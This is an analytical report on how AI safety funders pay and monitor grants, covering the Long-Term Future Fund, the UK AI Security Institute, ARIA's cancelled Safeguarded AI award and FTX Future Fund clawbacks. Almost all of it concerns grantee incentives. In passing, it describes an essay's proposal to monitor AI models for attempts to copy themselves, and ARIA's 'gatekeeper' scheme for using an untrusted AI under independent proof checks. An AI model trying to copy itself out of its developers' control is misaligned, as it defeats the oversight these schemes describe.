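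The fund has said that it evaluates past work in detail when a grantee applies for renewal, and otherwise looks back informally, mainly at grants that were controversial or seemed to have gone especially well or badly. These checks therefore can't show how often ordinary grants go wrong. By 2024 the fund had commissioned some retrospective work and was unhappy with the results.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund to donors as a top-rated option. The assessors acknowledged conflicts of interest and limited access to information, partly because the fund had not been set up with such an evaluation in mind. They assessed whether the fund was a good place to give, and didn't check how individual grantees had spent their money.

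No one has yet measured the rate of diversion or padding among AI safety grantees, and these reviews document no proven case of either. No AI safety funder appears to publish how many of its grantees finish on time, how many ask for extensions and why, how much money they return, or how often it has tried to recover a grant. The manager who answered questions about Lone Pine said that grantees often ask to use a grant for something else, or to return money when they feel they have underperformed or want to stop early. That suggests considerable honesty, but it is one person's impression, not a count. The manager also thought that grantees, including those whose projects fail, tend to be overworked, though grantees have an obvious reason to seem busy when they talk to their funder.

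A random check would be more informative than another search of the internet. One reader suggested an automatic form that shows grantees their original application and asks how well they met its aims, with random checks of the answers. The sample would have to be fairly large. If auditors had checked the accounts of 23 randomly chosen grantees and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 12% at the usual 95% confidence level. With no misuse among 100 grantees, the upper limit would fall to about 3%. This assumes that the audits catch everything, which is plausible for private spending but much less so for slow work.

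Another reader suggested spending about 2% of the fund's grant money on an outside evaluator. If the fund granted $1 million a year, that would come to $60,000 for three years of grants, enough for 100 audits at an average of $600 each.

### Monitoring a larger flow of money

The fund is now closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers are stepping back. About $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which will also make small grants to individuals and new organisations. The manager who wrote the announcement says that grants to individuals and for-profit companies had taken a disproportionate amount of time because they were legally complex. Other funders are asking how to distribute billions of dollars from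 employees of AI companies.

Many of these new donors have never made a grant. They have no past dealings with applicants and may not know whom to ask about them, so formal checks are more necessary for them than for an experienced grantmaker who has followed the same researchers for years.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that they should agree on a handful of indicators in writing with each grantee before sending any money. The grantee estimates the probability of success for each one, and both sides score the results once a year, including the failures. He estimates that this takes a grantee about half a day. Lewars has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm with a monitoring specialist on staff. He recommends that donors giving more than $1 million a year hire a consultant or firm with this kind of expertise.

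He is mainly concerned with AI governance, the work of shaping laws and policies on AI, where grantees often report activity instead of results. One grantee, whose field he doesn't name, told one of his clients, a donor, that it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it said that only four of them (20%) had been implemented even in part. Its original report was accurate but left out this more important figure, which the donor hadn't asked for.

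The probabilities are meant to help identify two kinds of bad target. A fundraiser may promise several impressive results, and asking the people who will do the work to estimate the chance of each one shows how unlikely some of them are. A grantee may also choose targets that are too easy. When Lewars sees a 95% chance of success, he looks more closely at whether the target is worth reaching. A climate advocacy group he worked with in 2025 estimated a 25% chance of protecting one government loan subsidy and a 60% chance of preserving certain tax credits, so the donor knew in advance that some failures were likely.

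Such numbers would have been useful in the video game case. If the application had given a 40% chance of releasing a game within 18 months, the lack of one would not have been very surprising, and critics could have debated whether that chance was worth $100,000. If it had given a 95% chance, the fund would have had good reason to ask what went wrong.

But a donor can't learn much about one grantee's honesty from a few indicators. Suppose a grantee claims a 90% chance of success on each of five independent targets when the true chance is 60%. It will hit at least four of them about a third of the time, and the donor will see nothing wrong. Over 20 targets, the chance of hitting at least 16 falls to 5%. The method therefore works better for checking an organisation that a donor supports for several years, or the donor's own judgement across many grants, than for checking a researcher with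 a single six-month grant.

It is even less useful against diversion. An honest grantee who gave four independent targets a 25% chance each would miss all of them 32% of the time, so one who had done no work could report four failures without attracting much attention. Donors would still need to see some evidence of the work. Lewars doesn't propose that payments stop automatically when a grantee misses its targets. He thinks it can be reasonable to keep funding difficult work that missed every target, as long as the donor takes the results into account.

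A much stricter proposal is to hold the money in escrow until the work is verified. *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* argues that researchers have every incentive to present their work as safety research to attract donations, and that hiring more people to judge applications won't solve this. It proposes that an AI developer receive money only after supplying cryptographic proof of how it used its computing power, backed by sensors on the chips. A separate auditing system would monitor the developer's models for forbidden behaviour, such as attempts to copy themselves, and freeze the funding within milliseconds if it detected any.

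A reply to the essay objects that philanthropic money for AI safety mostly goes to academic groups, non-profits and small research teams, rather than to the large AI companies, which pay for their own safety work out of revenue. It adds that funders already ask these recipients for defined deliverables when trust is low and give general support when trust is high. The reply describes the verification of computing power as very promising, but as a tool for governments regulating AI companies.

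The objection to the technical scheme is convincing. A record of chip use could not show whether Lone Pine had designed a game, or whether a researcher had spent six months thinking about the right question. With an automatic freeze, a faulty sensor could also stop payments that grantees had earned. As in the earlier two-stage example, withholding too many earned payments can be worse than paying the full grant on the first day.

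The reply is less reassuring about existing practice because it gives no data on how often funders ask for deliverables or what happens when none arrive. Lone Pine's grant had a clear deliverable, but the fund did not make any payment depend on it. Sorting grantees by trust is also easier for established funders than for the new donors whose money started the debate. Escrow could help those donors without sensors or cryptography. A third party could hold the second half of a grant and release it once a named reviewer had seen the prototype.

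Monitoring of this kind takes time from both researchers and funders. Half a day of paperwork is a small part of a six-month grant, but a researcher whose five funders all want different indicators would lose two and a half days. Funders would probably lose more time. A Long-Term Future Fund manager who had tried forecasting in another job found that writing a useful set of predictions took at least five to ten hours, and that it also took a long time to get five people who tend to disagree to settle on the wording. At five to ten hours each, predictions for 200 grants would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or between half and all of one employee's working year.

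A donor giving away tens of millions of dollars can easily afford another employee. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that will distribute much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, and 2% of that would provide $300,000 to $500,000 for checking results. A small fund would do better to keep its ordinary grants simple, ask every grantee for a short report with evidence of work, and save negotiated milestones for its largest grants.

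Lewars treats a refusal to agree on clear indicators as a serious warning sign. That may be fair for an established advocacy group that wants several million dollars. But a good researcher with other offers might refuse because another funder asks for less, and a donor who insisted on indicators would be left with the applicants who had no other offers.

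## UK AI Security Institute grants: payment after the work is done

The Long-Term Future Fund sent Lone Pine the whole $100,000 without waiting for a prototype. Grantees of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally pay for a month of work themselves and then claim the money back.

AISI's original terms were harsher. On 5 March 2025 it opened the Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for AI security research. AISI planned to pay at the end of each project, after approving a final evaluation report, and to consider earlier part payments case by case. Three months later, having received more than a hundred applications, it switched to monthly payments in arrears. It made the change in response to feedback from potential applicants, to ease cash-flow problems, particularly for smaller organisations.

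Under the newer terms in AISI's *Grants*, a grantee must submit a report on its milestones to receive each payment. In exceptional cases, AISI will consider making one payment before the work starts. AISI's *How to apply* gives the same terms for the Alignment Project, a larger fund that opened on 30 July 2025.

### Two funds and their missing second rounds

The Alignment Project's first round received applications from 466 institutions, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and announced 60 winners in February 2026. One winner is Dirk Bergemann, who co-wrote the model of a funder that can't commit to a stopping date. His team is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

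Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The £27 million in total support averages £450,000 across 60 grants, though some of it may be computing credits rather than cash. Some grantees may have different payment terms, because AISI's partners can use their own agreements. For example, Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers have grants from a programme of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

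The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round was due to open in summer 2026. AISI later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but gave no reason. It still expects to run other academic grant programmes. In October 2026 the government promised AISI an extra £120 million, but CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* mentions no new grant round.

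AISI also planned a second phase for an earlier programme on how society can withstand the risks of AI. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* describes a first phase of exploratory projects costing up to £200,000 each, whose results would help AISI choose larger projects for the second. One of the main tests of the first phase's success was whether it found promising directions for those larger grants. AISI selected 20 projects for the first phase, but its list of grant programmes shows no second phase, so it is unclear whether it will award the larger grants.

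AISI hadn't promised any particular grantee a second grant. Still, researchers working partly for the chance of one now have less reason to count on it, especially since ARIA, another British public funder, cancelled the second stage of a two-phase AI safety award. They may still have an incentive to finish, because a good record could also help them with other funders.

### Following the money for a year

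DSIT publishes the standard agreement for the Alignment Project grants that it funds itself. The grantee does each month's work and pays for it, then has until the tenth working day of the next month to submit a claim, with receipts or invoices if DSIT asks for them. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, but the payment terms set no deadline for approval.

Suppose a 12-month project costs £240,000 and the grantee spends £20,000 a month. If each payment arrives one month after the end of the month it covers, the grantee receives nothing until the end of month 2, by which time it has spent £40,000. The first payment reduces this shortfall to £20,000, and another month of work brings it back to £40,000. The grantee has to keep covering a shortfall of between £20,000 and £40,000 until the work ends.

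Payment can take longer under DSIT's timetable. A grantee that submits its claim two weeks after the month ends, and receives approval the same day, might wait another 30 days for the money. It would have spent about £49,000 before receiving anything, or about £58,000 if approval took two weeks. One disputed claim would add £20,000 to the unreimbursed total until the two sides resolved it.

The table compares several ways of paying for this project. It assumes that the grantee can borrow at 12% a year, another invented number, and that DSIT approves claims on the day it receives them.

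| When the funder pays | Most the grantee has to carry | Interest on a loan to cover it | Most the funder has paid ahead of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | £0 | £0 | £240,000 |
| £50,000 at the start, then monthly on DSIT's timetable | £0 | £0 | £50,000 |
| Monthly, one month after each month ends | £40,000 | £3,600 | £0 |
| Monthly, on DSIT's timetable | £49,000 | £4,700 | £0 |
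| Everything at the end | £240,000 | £14,400 | £0 |

In the second row, the funder deducts the £50,000 from the last few claims. The last row assumes that the funder pays on the day the work finishes. If the funder took two months to approve the final report and send the money, which could easily have happened under the Challenge Fund's original terms, the interest would rise to £19,200.

AISI's change of terms therefore reduced what the grantee in the example has to find from the project's full cost to about a fifth of it. That can still be a lot of money. With a grant of £450,000 in cash, spread evenly over a year, the grantee would have to cover about £92,000 while waiting for payment.

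AISI recommends that the projects it funds directly last four to six months. A shorter project with the same monthly cost has the same cash-flow problem when payment is monthly in arrears, because the grantee waits just as long for each payment.

### Who can afford to wait

A university can usually cover £49,000 from its reserves, and its researchers may not notice the delay. A new non-profit with one grant might have to borrow the money or ask staff to wait for their salaries. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists staff, materials, software licences, travel and some overheads among the eligible costs. Loan interest doesn't fit any of these categories, so the grantee would probably have to pay it from other income.

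AISI's entry rules also favour established organisations. It invites independent teams to apply, but the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which excludes most PhD students and researchers without an employer. AISI also rejects applicants whose finances it considers unstable. This protects public money, but it excludes some of the groups that would struggle most with payment in arrears. A low failure rate among AISI's grantees would therefore not show that the payment terms suit small groups.

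Smaller companies often cannot win public contracts because they lack cash reserves, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), and the new scheme offers upfront payments where appropriate. The scheme buys technology rather than funding research, but a small research group also struggles to pay its staff while it waits for the government's money.

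AISI could solve most of the problem by using its exception for advance payments more often. A £50,000 advance would spare the grantee in the example from borrowing, and AISI would never have more than 21% of the grant at risk. If the grantee spent the advance on something else, it would have no valid costs to claim and would receive nothing more. AISI may have good reasons to reserve advances for exceptional cases, since a public body that loses £50,000 to fraud has to explain the loss to auditors and Parliament. But an individual or a new group with no savings needs an advance.

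The grantee also bears the risk that DSIT will change its mind. DSIT reviews each grant monthly and can then reduce it, change the performance measures or end the agreement. The standard agreement shortens the notice period for termination without fault from three months to 30 working days, or about six weeks. If the money stops, a university might be able to move a researcher to another project, but a small group that had hired someone for a year might have no other work for them. Payment also requires Treasury approval unless DSIT waives this in writing.

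A cautious group might respond by hiring people on short contracts or proposing only work it could abandon with little loss. DSIT would then be funding less ambitious research even if it never ended a grant early. There is no public evidence that DSIT ends grants lightly, but a first-time applicant has little besides the written terms to judge by.

### What a monthly report can show

Because DSIT pays in arrears, a grantee has no advance to divert, and one that wanted to claim for a car would have to disguise it as a research expense. DSIT can inspect receipts, requires independent confirmation every year that the grantee used the grant properly, and can audit the grantee for up to seven years after the agreement ends.

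These checks work less well for salaries, which are probably the largest cost in many projects. If a researcher spends a month on an unrelated paper, the payslip is still genuine and doesn't reveal the diversion. AISI requires a full audit trail for staff time, but this may be little more than timesheets that researchers fill in themselves.

The monthly reports could help if they showed what the researcher had achieved. Under the original Challenge Fund terms, AISI would have paid after the "submission and approval" of a final report. The newer terms mention only the submission of milestone-based reports, but DSIT's agreement is stricter: DSIT must be satisfied that the grantee has delivered the month's activities. The agreement also has space to list each month's deliverables.

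A grantee can deliver an agreed activity without getting the result it hoped for. Suppose it has agreed to test whether a new training method makes 20 AI models more honest. It can complete this task even if the method fails. This is sensible, because otherwise the grantee would have to pay for properly run tests whenever a method failed. But a researcher who ran the tests carelessly could submit a similar report, and DSIT would learn the difference only if someone examined the data.

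AISI's research sponsors could do this. Each shortlisted applicant works with a sponsor, an AISI expert who helps to improve the proposal and may later meet the grantee to discuss progress and findings. An expert who already understands the project is much more likely than an accountant to notice superficial work. However, visits to the lab aren't compulsory, and the sponsor may want the project to succeed after helping to design it. AISI keeps sponsors off the final selection panel to avoid this kind of bias, and it could ask a different expert to check the most important milestones for the same reason.

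If all 60 projects reported monthly and each report took two hours to check closely, a year of reports would take 1,440 hours to review, or most of one employee's working year. In many months there would be no result to check. A brief monthly look at spending and an expert review every six months would probably detect more slow work than 12 routine reviews.

If the reports show only activity, monthly payment does little to discourage slow work, as with the unverified milestone in the two-stage example. It may also encourage padding. A researcher who finishes the £240,000 project three months early can no longer claim the last £60,000 in costs, and so has a financial incentive to find something else to do until the year ends. The fusion programme's fixed milestone payments gave companies the opposite incentive.

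AISI could counter this by keeping 10% of each payment until it had approved the final report. This would give the grantee a £24,000 incentive to complete the work. Without the retention, a grantee paid on DSIT's timetable would still be owed about £40,000 at the end of the project, but for work it had already done in the last two months, not as a reward for finishing. The grantee would have to cover the withheld money itself in the meantime, so the retention would work best alongside an advance.

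AISI has some power over unfinished projects. Grantees have to report delays, and if they can't complete the work, AISI holds a formal review. It may then stop the funding or ask for part of it back, unless the grantee has a valid reason. AISI doesn't define a valid reason, so grantees can't be certain in advance that they will keep the money if an experiment fails.

The rules on changing topic are clearer but stricter. A grantee may not alter the funded activities on its own, but DSIT can do so with reasonable written notice. DSIT also treats any use of the grant outside its agreed purpose as a financial irregularity, the same category as fraud and theft, and can suspend payments while the grantee investigates. A researcher who moves to a more promising safety question without telling DSIT could therefore face the same initial response as one who steals the money. The Howard Hughes results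 suggest that some good research would be lost if grantees took these terms literally and never asked for a change.

### Larger instalments and computing credits

Some funders accept more risk of diversion so that grantees don't have to finance the work themselves. Under Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), grantees usually receive the whole sum at once. Foresight, a US non-profit, awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to just over $300,000, and individuals can apply. It may pay for larger, multi-year projects in tranches, each released once the grantee has completed and reported the previous milestones.

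If a funder paid for the £240,000 project in two equal tranches, the grantee would have £120,000 from the start and would not need to borrow. The funder would risk losing £120,000 at a time, but would judge only one milestone before the second payment. If that decision came a month late, the grantee would be £20,000 short, about the same as after one disputed claim under monthly payment in arrears.

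But the single decision matters much more to the grantee. A harsh reviewer could cost it half the grant, whereas one rejected monthly claim would cost it £20,000. Foresight also makes later tranches conditional on using the money "wisely", which is hard to define in advance. A grantee that met every milestone might still worry that Foresight would disapprove of how it had spent the first tranche. A list of prohibited uses would make the promise of a second payment easier to believe.

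Paying small grants in one sum makes sense given the work of negotiating and checking milestones. Foresight still asks all its grantees to report twice a year on their spending and progress, so it can learn about a problem even when it has no later payment to withhold.

A funder can also limit diversion by giving something other than cash. Thinking Machines, for example, offers credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to its *Safety Research Grants*, the company works with grantees for up to six months and schedules check-ins to suit the project. Applicants needed only a one-page summary, their CVs and some basic details, and it planned to review proposals within a week of the deadline.

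A grantee could still use the credits for a different paper or a commercial product. Usage records could show that the grantee had trained a model, but it might take an expert to tell whether the model was related to the promised research. A check-in would be a good time to ask the grantee about this. The credits also don't cover living expenses for a researcher who has no income while doing the work.

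Computing credits could be more useful as part of a larger grant. The Alignment Project can provide them along with cash, so the grantee doesn't have to pay for computing and then wait to be reimbursed. If computing made up a quarter of the £240,000 project and AISI supplied it directly, the most the grantee would have to cover while waiting for payment on DSIT's timetable would fall from £49,000 to about £37,000.

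None of the three funders appears to have published figures on how many projects finished on time, so it is hard to say which of these arrangements works best in practice. AISI also doesn't appear to publish how many claims it refuses or how long grantees wait for payment. Any four-to-six-month projects that began soon after the February 2026 announcement should have ended by now, and DSIT requires its grantees to report every delay immediately. AISI could therefore publish at least a count of late projects and the usual time between claim and payment without asking grantees for more paperwork.

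## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a second stage that was cancelled

In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) paid several teams to prepare for an £18 million AI safety award, then cancelled the award before choosing a winner because it had decided that the money would do more good elsewhere. None of the teams is known to have missed a milestone.

ARIA is a British public agency for ambitious, risky research. It is sponsored by DSIT, the department behind AISI. It dates from 2022 and is modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency. The government wanted it to be free from "red tape", according to *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers's critical investigation of some of ARIA's other grants.

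ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea that people could use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. Suppose an electricity company wants AI to help run its grid. Experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and specify what must not happen, such as a blackout. A powerful AI system, kept isolated, would then design a controller and supply a proof that the risk of a blackout stays below an agreed limit. The company would use the controller only if the proof passed an independent check. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

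The programme had three parts. Technical Area 1 would build the mathematical tools, Technical Area 2 would train AI models to use them, and Technical Area 3 would try the system in fields such as energy and transport. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) warned that the structure of Technical Area 2 might change. The £18 million award for Technical Area 2 made up almost a third of the programme's budget.

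### What the teams were competing for

ARIA first outlined the competition in *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, where it said it intended to make a single award if the proposals were credible. It set out the details in two 2025 calls for proposals, both titled *Safeguarded AI*, dated 2 April for Phase 1 and 25 June for Phase 2.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £1 million in total | £18 million |
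| Recipients | Up to five teams | One non-profit |
| Duration | 3.5 months | Early 2026 to the end of 2027 |
| Work | Write a full proposal for Phase 2 | Train and test the AI models |
| Reporting | A short report on progress and costs at the end | Technical milestones, plus short quarterly reports on progress and costs |

A Phase 2 application could run to 50 pages, most of them for questions about the new organisation. ARIA asked how the board would work, how the organisation would prevent theft of its models, and how it would keep future profits from distorting its mission. Applicants also needed commitments from other funders to provide at least £3.6 million if the application won, and ideally letters from the people they planned to hire.

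Applicants were to propose the technical milestones, and the winner would agree the final version with ARIA at the start of the project. ARIA would have had strong bargaining power while several teams were competing for its money. Insisting on harder milestones would have been more awkward after it had chosen one team and rejected the others.

By the time it opened Phase 2, ARIA had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1. It doesn't appear to have published the exact number or how many completed a proposal. If five teams shared the £1 million equally, each would have received £200,000 for the equivalent of one or two people working for 3.5 months. That would probably have covered the cost of preparing, including legal advice on setting up an organisation, which ARIA allowed them to claim.

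But Phase 2 was also open to teams that had received nothing in Phase 1. Until August, ARIA accepted late Phase 1 proposals from teams that would get no money but could discuss their ideas with the programme's leaders. An unfunded team that prepared as thoroughly as a funded one might have had to find up to £200,000 itself.

### Why ARIA stopped

David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). The most advanced AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities Technical Area 2 was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary models, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had once hoped.

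Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody for Phase 2. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop the competition. Dalrymple says the option hadn't occurred to him so close to the end of the application period. He quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive. ARIA gives no date for these conversations, so it is unclear whether the teams had already submitted their proposals, which were due on 1 October.

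The £18 million went to Technical Area 1. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, she says the funding was moved to make the tools more ambitious and speed up their delivery. She says the wider change of direction was also partly because countries had become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

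There is good evidence that AI was improving quickly. Dalrymple cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a software task AI models can complete. Ammann cites a test in which a model rebuilt a 16,000-line software package by itself, which would have taken a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. But these results are about software, and Technical Area 2 also required models that could describe a power grid mathematically and reason reliably about it. It was a matter of judgement whether ordinary models would soon be good enough at that.

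ARIA had anticipated this possibility. It required applicants to choose a measure of success for each technical objective, test how well existing tools performed on it, and forecast how much that performance would improve over two years, accounting for general progress in AI and assuming no slowdown. The teams had therefore spent months on the question that led ARIA to cancel the second stage. Dalrymple doesn't mention their forecasts in his account, though they might have supported his view or given him reasons to doubt it.

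### The right to award nothing

ARIA had warned in the Phase 1 call that it "may choose to fund zero teams" if it was not confident enough in any of them. The teams therefore had no promise of an £18 million award, even if they all did what ARIA asked.

However, the warning was about the quality of the applicants, so a team that read it could reasonably conclude that a stronger proposal would make the award more likely. It didn't cover the possibility that ARIA would lose interest in the research, which no proposal could prevent. ARIA didn't repeat the warning in the Phase 2 call, where it said that it planned to make the award.

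Cancelling was still kinder than completing a selection that ARIA expected to end without a winner. The technical interviews it had planned for November would have taken more of the applicants' and outside reviewers' time.

### What the freedom to stop is worth

A funder that can stop after the first stage may learn something in the meantime that changes how much it values the second. Let V be what the second stage would achieve, and C what the same money would achieve elsewhere. A funder that has to continue gets V, even when C is larger. A funder that is free to stop gets whichever is larger. The freedom is therefore worth

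E[max(C − V, 0)],

which is the average amount by which the alternative turns out to be better, counting zero whenever the original plan is still the better one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second stage costs £18 million and the money would do £18 million of good elsewhere. The second stage has a 60% chance of doing £40 million of good and a 40% chance of being overtaken by ordinary AI models, which would leave it worth only £5 million. A funder that must continue can expect £26 million of good, while one that can stop and spend the money elsewhere can expect £31.2 million. The freedom to stop is therefore worth £5.2 million, several times what ARIA budgeted for Phase 1.

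If the chance of being overtaken were only 10%, the freedom would be worth £1.3 million. If the odds were unchanged but the alternative did £25 million of good, it would be worth £8 million. The freedom is therefore most valuable to a funder that has other good projects to support and works in a field that changes quickly. Both conditions seem to hold in AI safety, where a plan can become outdated within months.

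ARIA spent at most £1 million on Phase 1, about 5% of what it had planned for both phases. If it had awarded the whole £19 million at the start, a new organisation might have hired staff and rented an office by the time ARIA changed its plans, and ending the project would have been much more painful.

ARIA saved this money more because of the delay between the phases than because of anything the teams produced. As far as its account shows, it learned what it needed from AI models that other organisations had released. It would have learned the same by waiting six months without funding anyone. Phase 1 would have been more useful if the research had still looked worthwhile, because ARIA would then have needed detailed proposals to choose between the teams.

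Other parts of the programme also depended on Technical Area 2. Its team was due to approve the requirements for the new software tools in May 2026 and start maintaining their code in 2027. Ammann lists long-term maintenance of the tools among the questions ARIA still has to resolve. The cost of finding someone else to do this work would reduce any saving from the cancellation.

### When stopping weakens the incentive to work

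The cost to ARIA's teams is easier to understand from the position of a team deciding how hard to work on its proposal. Suppose that winning the award is worth £1 million to the team's founders, counting salaries, reputation and the chance to do research they care about. A thorough proposal has a 20% chance of winning and a careless one has a 5% chance. The thorough proposal takes an extra £75,000 of unpaid effort. (The example is invented and describes none of the actual teams.)

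If the award is certain to go ahead, the extra effort is worth £150,000 to the founders, so they make it. If they think there is a 60% chance that the funder will cancel for reasons of its own, the effort is worth only £60,000, and they do the minimum. The break-even point is a 50% chance of cancellation.

The reason for stopping matters because it determines whether the grantee can do anything about it:

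- **A missed milestone.** Good work reduces the risk of losing the money, so the threat gives the grantee a reason to do it.
- **A better use of the money.** Good work makes little difference to this risk, so it weakens the incentive to work honestly, just as withholding some earned second tranches did in the earlier two-stage example.
- **A change of mind.** A funder may acquire a new director or simply lose interest. This weakens the incentive in the same way, but the grantee has less chance of predicting it, since there may be no outside event to watch for.

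Most of ARIA's explanation is about a better use for the money. The growing doubt about an international agreement is closer to a change of mind, although events prompted that too. Outsiders can check whether AI models improved, but not how ARIA's view of the research's value changed. A team that can't see ARIA's reasoning might expect another cancellation whenever the agency's views shift.

ARIA's decision is also weak evidence of whether it would penalise a missed milestone. ARIA cancelled research it no longer wanted, which is easy even for the funder in Bergemann and Hege's model, whereas it is hard to stop a project that still looks worth funding.

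The cancellation mainly weakens incentives for future applicants. ARIA made its decision around the end of Phase 1, when the teams had done nearly all their work, so it could hardly have made them less diligent. None of the teams appears to have commented publicly on the cancellation, and nobody is known to have alleged that any team misused its money.

A funder could remain free to cancel and still repair much of the damage by promising a cancellation fee. In the example with a 60% chance of cancellation, the founders need another £15,000 of expected reward to make a thorough proposal worthwhile. The funder could promise to pay £25,000 to each team that submitted a complete and credible proposal if it cancelled for reasons unrelated to the proposals. For five teams, this would cost £125,000 when the funder cancelled, or 0.7% of an £18 million award. The funder would still have to read the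 proposals, because otherwise careless teams could collect the fee too.

It could also announce in advance what would make it stop. ARIA was already asking applicants to test existing tools against each technical objective. It could have chosen its own test and said that Phase 2 would go ahead unless an ordinary model reached a certain score by October. The teams could then have followed the scores and judged their own prospects. But a fixed test might miss other good reasons to stop, and a funder that wanted to be free to act on those would still need the fee.

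### Losing the second stage halfway through

Technical Area 3 bears more directly on incentives, because its teams still had work to do when their second stage was cancelled. ARIA had planned two phases here as well, with the second for successful teams, according to a 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine research teams were taking part by April 2025. Oxford led two of the projects.

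In 2026 ARIA dropped the planned Phase 2 call and turned to cybersecurity. It explained on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had hoped to demonstrate a safer alternative to selling open access to powerful, general-purpose AI. Its original plan had allowed that companies might keep the riskiest models private, but this was no longer realistic.

ARIA let every existing project run to its scheduled end, so no team lost funding that ARIA had already awarded. It also said it might extend a few projects that had made exceptional progress. This restored some of the incentive that the cancellation had removed, since a team could still earn more money by doing well. ARIA didn't say how many projects it might extend or what counted as exceptional progress, so an average team may have thought its chances were poor.

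Those chances had never been very good, because ARIA's original timetable would have narrowed the work to between two and four application areas in July 2026, and several of the nine teams would probably have had to stop anyway. Some teams also had other reasons to finish. One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now developing its methods with industrial partners. A company that hopes to sell the results will keep working without another grant from ARIA.

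### Shorter promises

ARIA's new cybersecurity projects aim to produce software that is mathematically proven to be free from certain kinds of security flaw. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation* (2026) argues that fewer weaknesses would let defenders concentrate their limited resources. ARIA had offered £20 million, according to the essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, and awarded £22 million to eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each.

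The teams work in eight-week sprints so that ARIA can raise its ambitions as AI improves. This reduces the risk that ARIA will again support a two-year plan that ordinary models have overtaken. But teams might pad their schedules if finishing a sprint's work early means getting a harder target for the next one. ARIA could avoid this by rewarding teams for what they achieve over the whole project.

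These projects are much easier to check than most safety research. A computer program can verify a proof, and a separate team hired by ARIA will attack the finished software to look for flaws. Specialists can still disagree about whether the proof covers the right property, because a program that is proven never to leak a password may still crash.

ARIA is still inviting proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building software. The funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now has a much broader warning than the one in 2025. ARIA may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early, and it doesn't limit this to cases where the proposals are weak.

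The new wording tells applicants more accurately what the risk is but doesn't reduce it. A sensible applicant will spend less on preparing a proposal, and a group without savings may not apply at all. The programme is also due to end in December 2027, and Ammann has not decided whether to hold another call for applications that year. Teams finishing their projects near the end can't count on good work earning them another grant from the programme.

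## The FTX Future Fund and the AI Safety Fund: when a funder or its administrator closes

Unlike ARIA, which could have paid for the stage it cancelled, the FTX Future Fund couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised, because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt in November 2022. Grantees who were still waiting for money lost it, and FTX's lawyers tried to take back money that other grantees had already received.

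### Less than nine months of grantmaking

The FTX Future Fund launched publicly in late February 2022, during the funding boom in which the Long-Term Future Fund paid for a video game. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million. They included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University, and $37,500 for one person's safety research.

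The fund did much of its work through more than 100 outside "regrantors", each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours. In one case it approved a grant within 24 hours, and a law student took up biosecurity work instead of a job at a law firm. Fast approval helps when the money arrives, but someone who turned down a job for a grant that never came would have lost both.

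The June figures count grants made rather than cash paid, and the fund kept making grants after June, so it is unclear how much had reached AI safety projects before the collapse.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had committed to. The five people who signed the resignation letter, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, had run the fund, so grantees also lost the people who knew what it had agreed. It is unclear how many of the unpaid grants were for AI safety.

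### Why creditors could reclaim the grants

FTX had publicly promised its foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue. But the grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's, according to the FTX Examiner (2024), an independent investigator appointed by the bankruptcy court.

A bankruptcy estate gathers what is left of a failed company for its creditors. US law lets it recover money that the company gave away in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company either meant to cheat its creditors or was already insolvent and got too little in return. Lawyers call these payments fraudulent transfers, though any fraud is the donor's. A recipient that was unaware of the fraud or insolvency is protected only up to the value of what it gave the company in exchange, and a charity has usually given nothing. The Future Fund was less than nine months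 old when FTX collapsed, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

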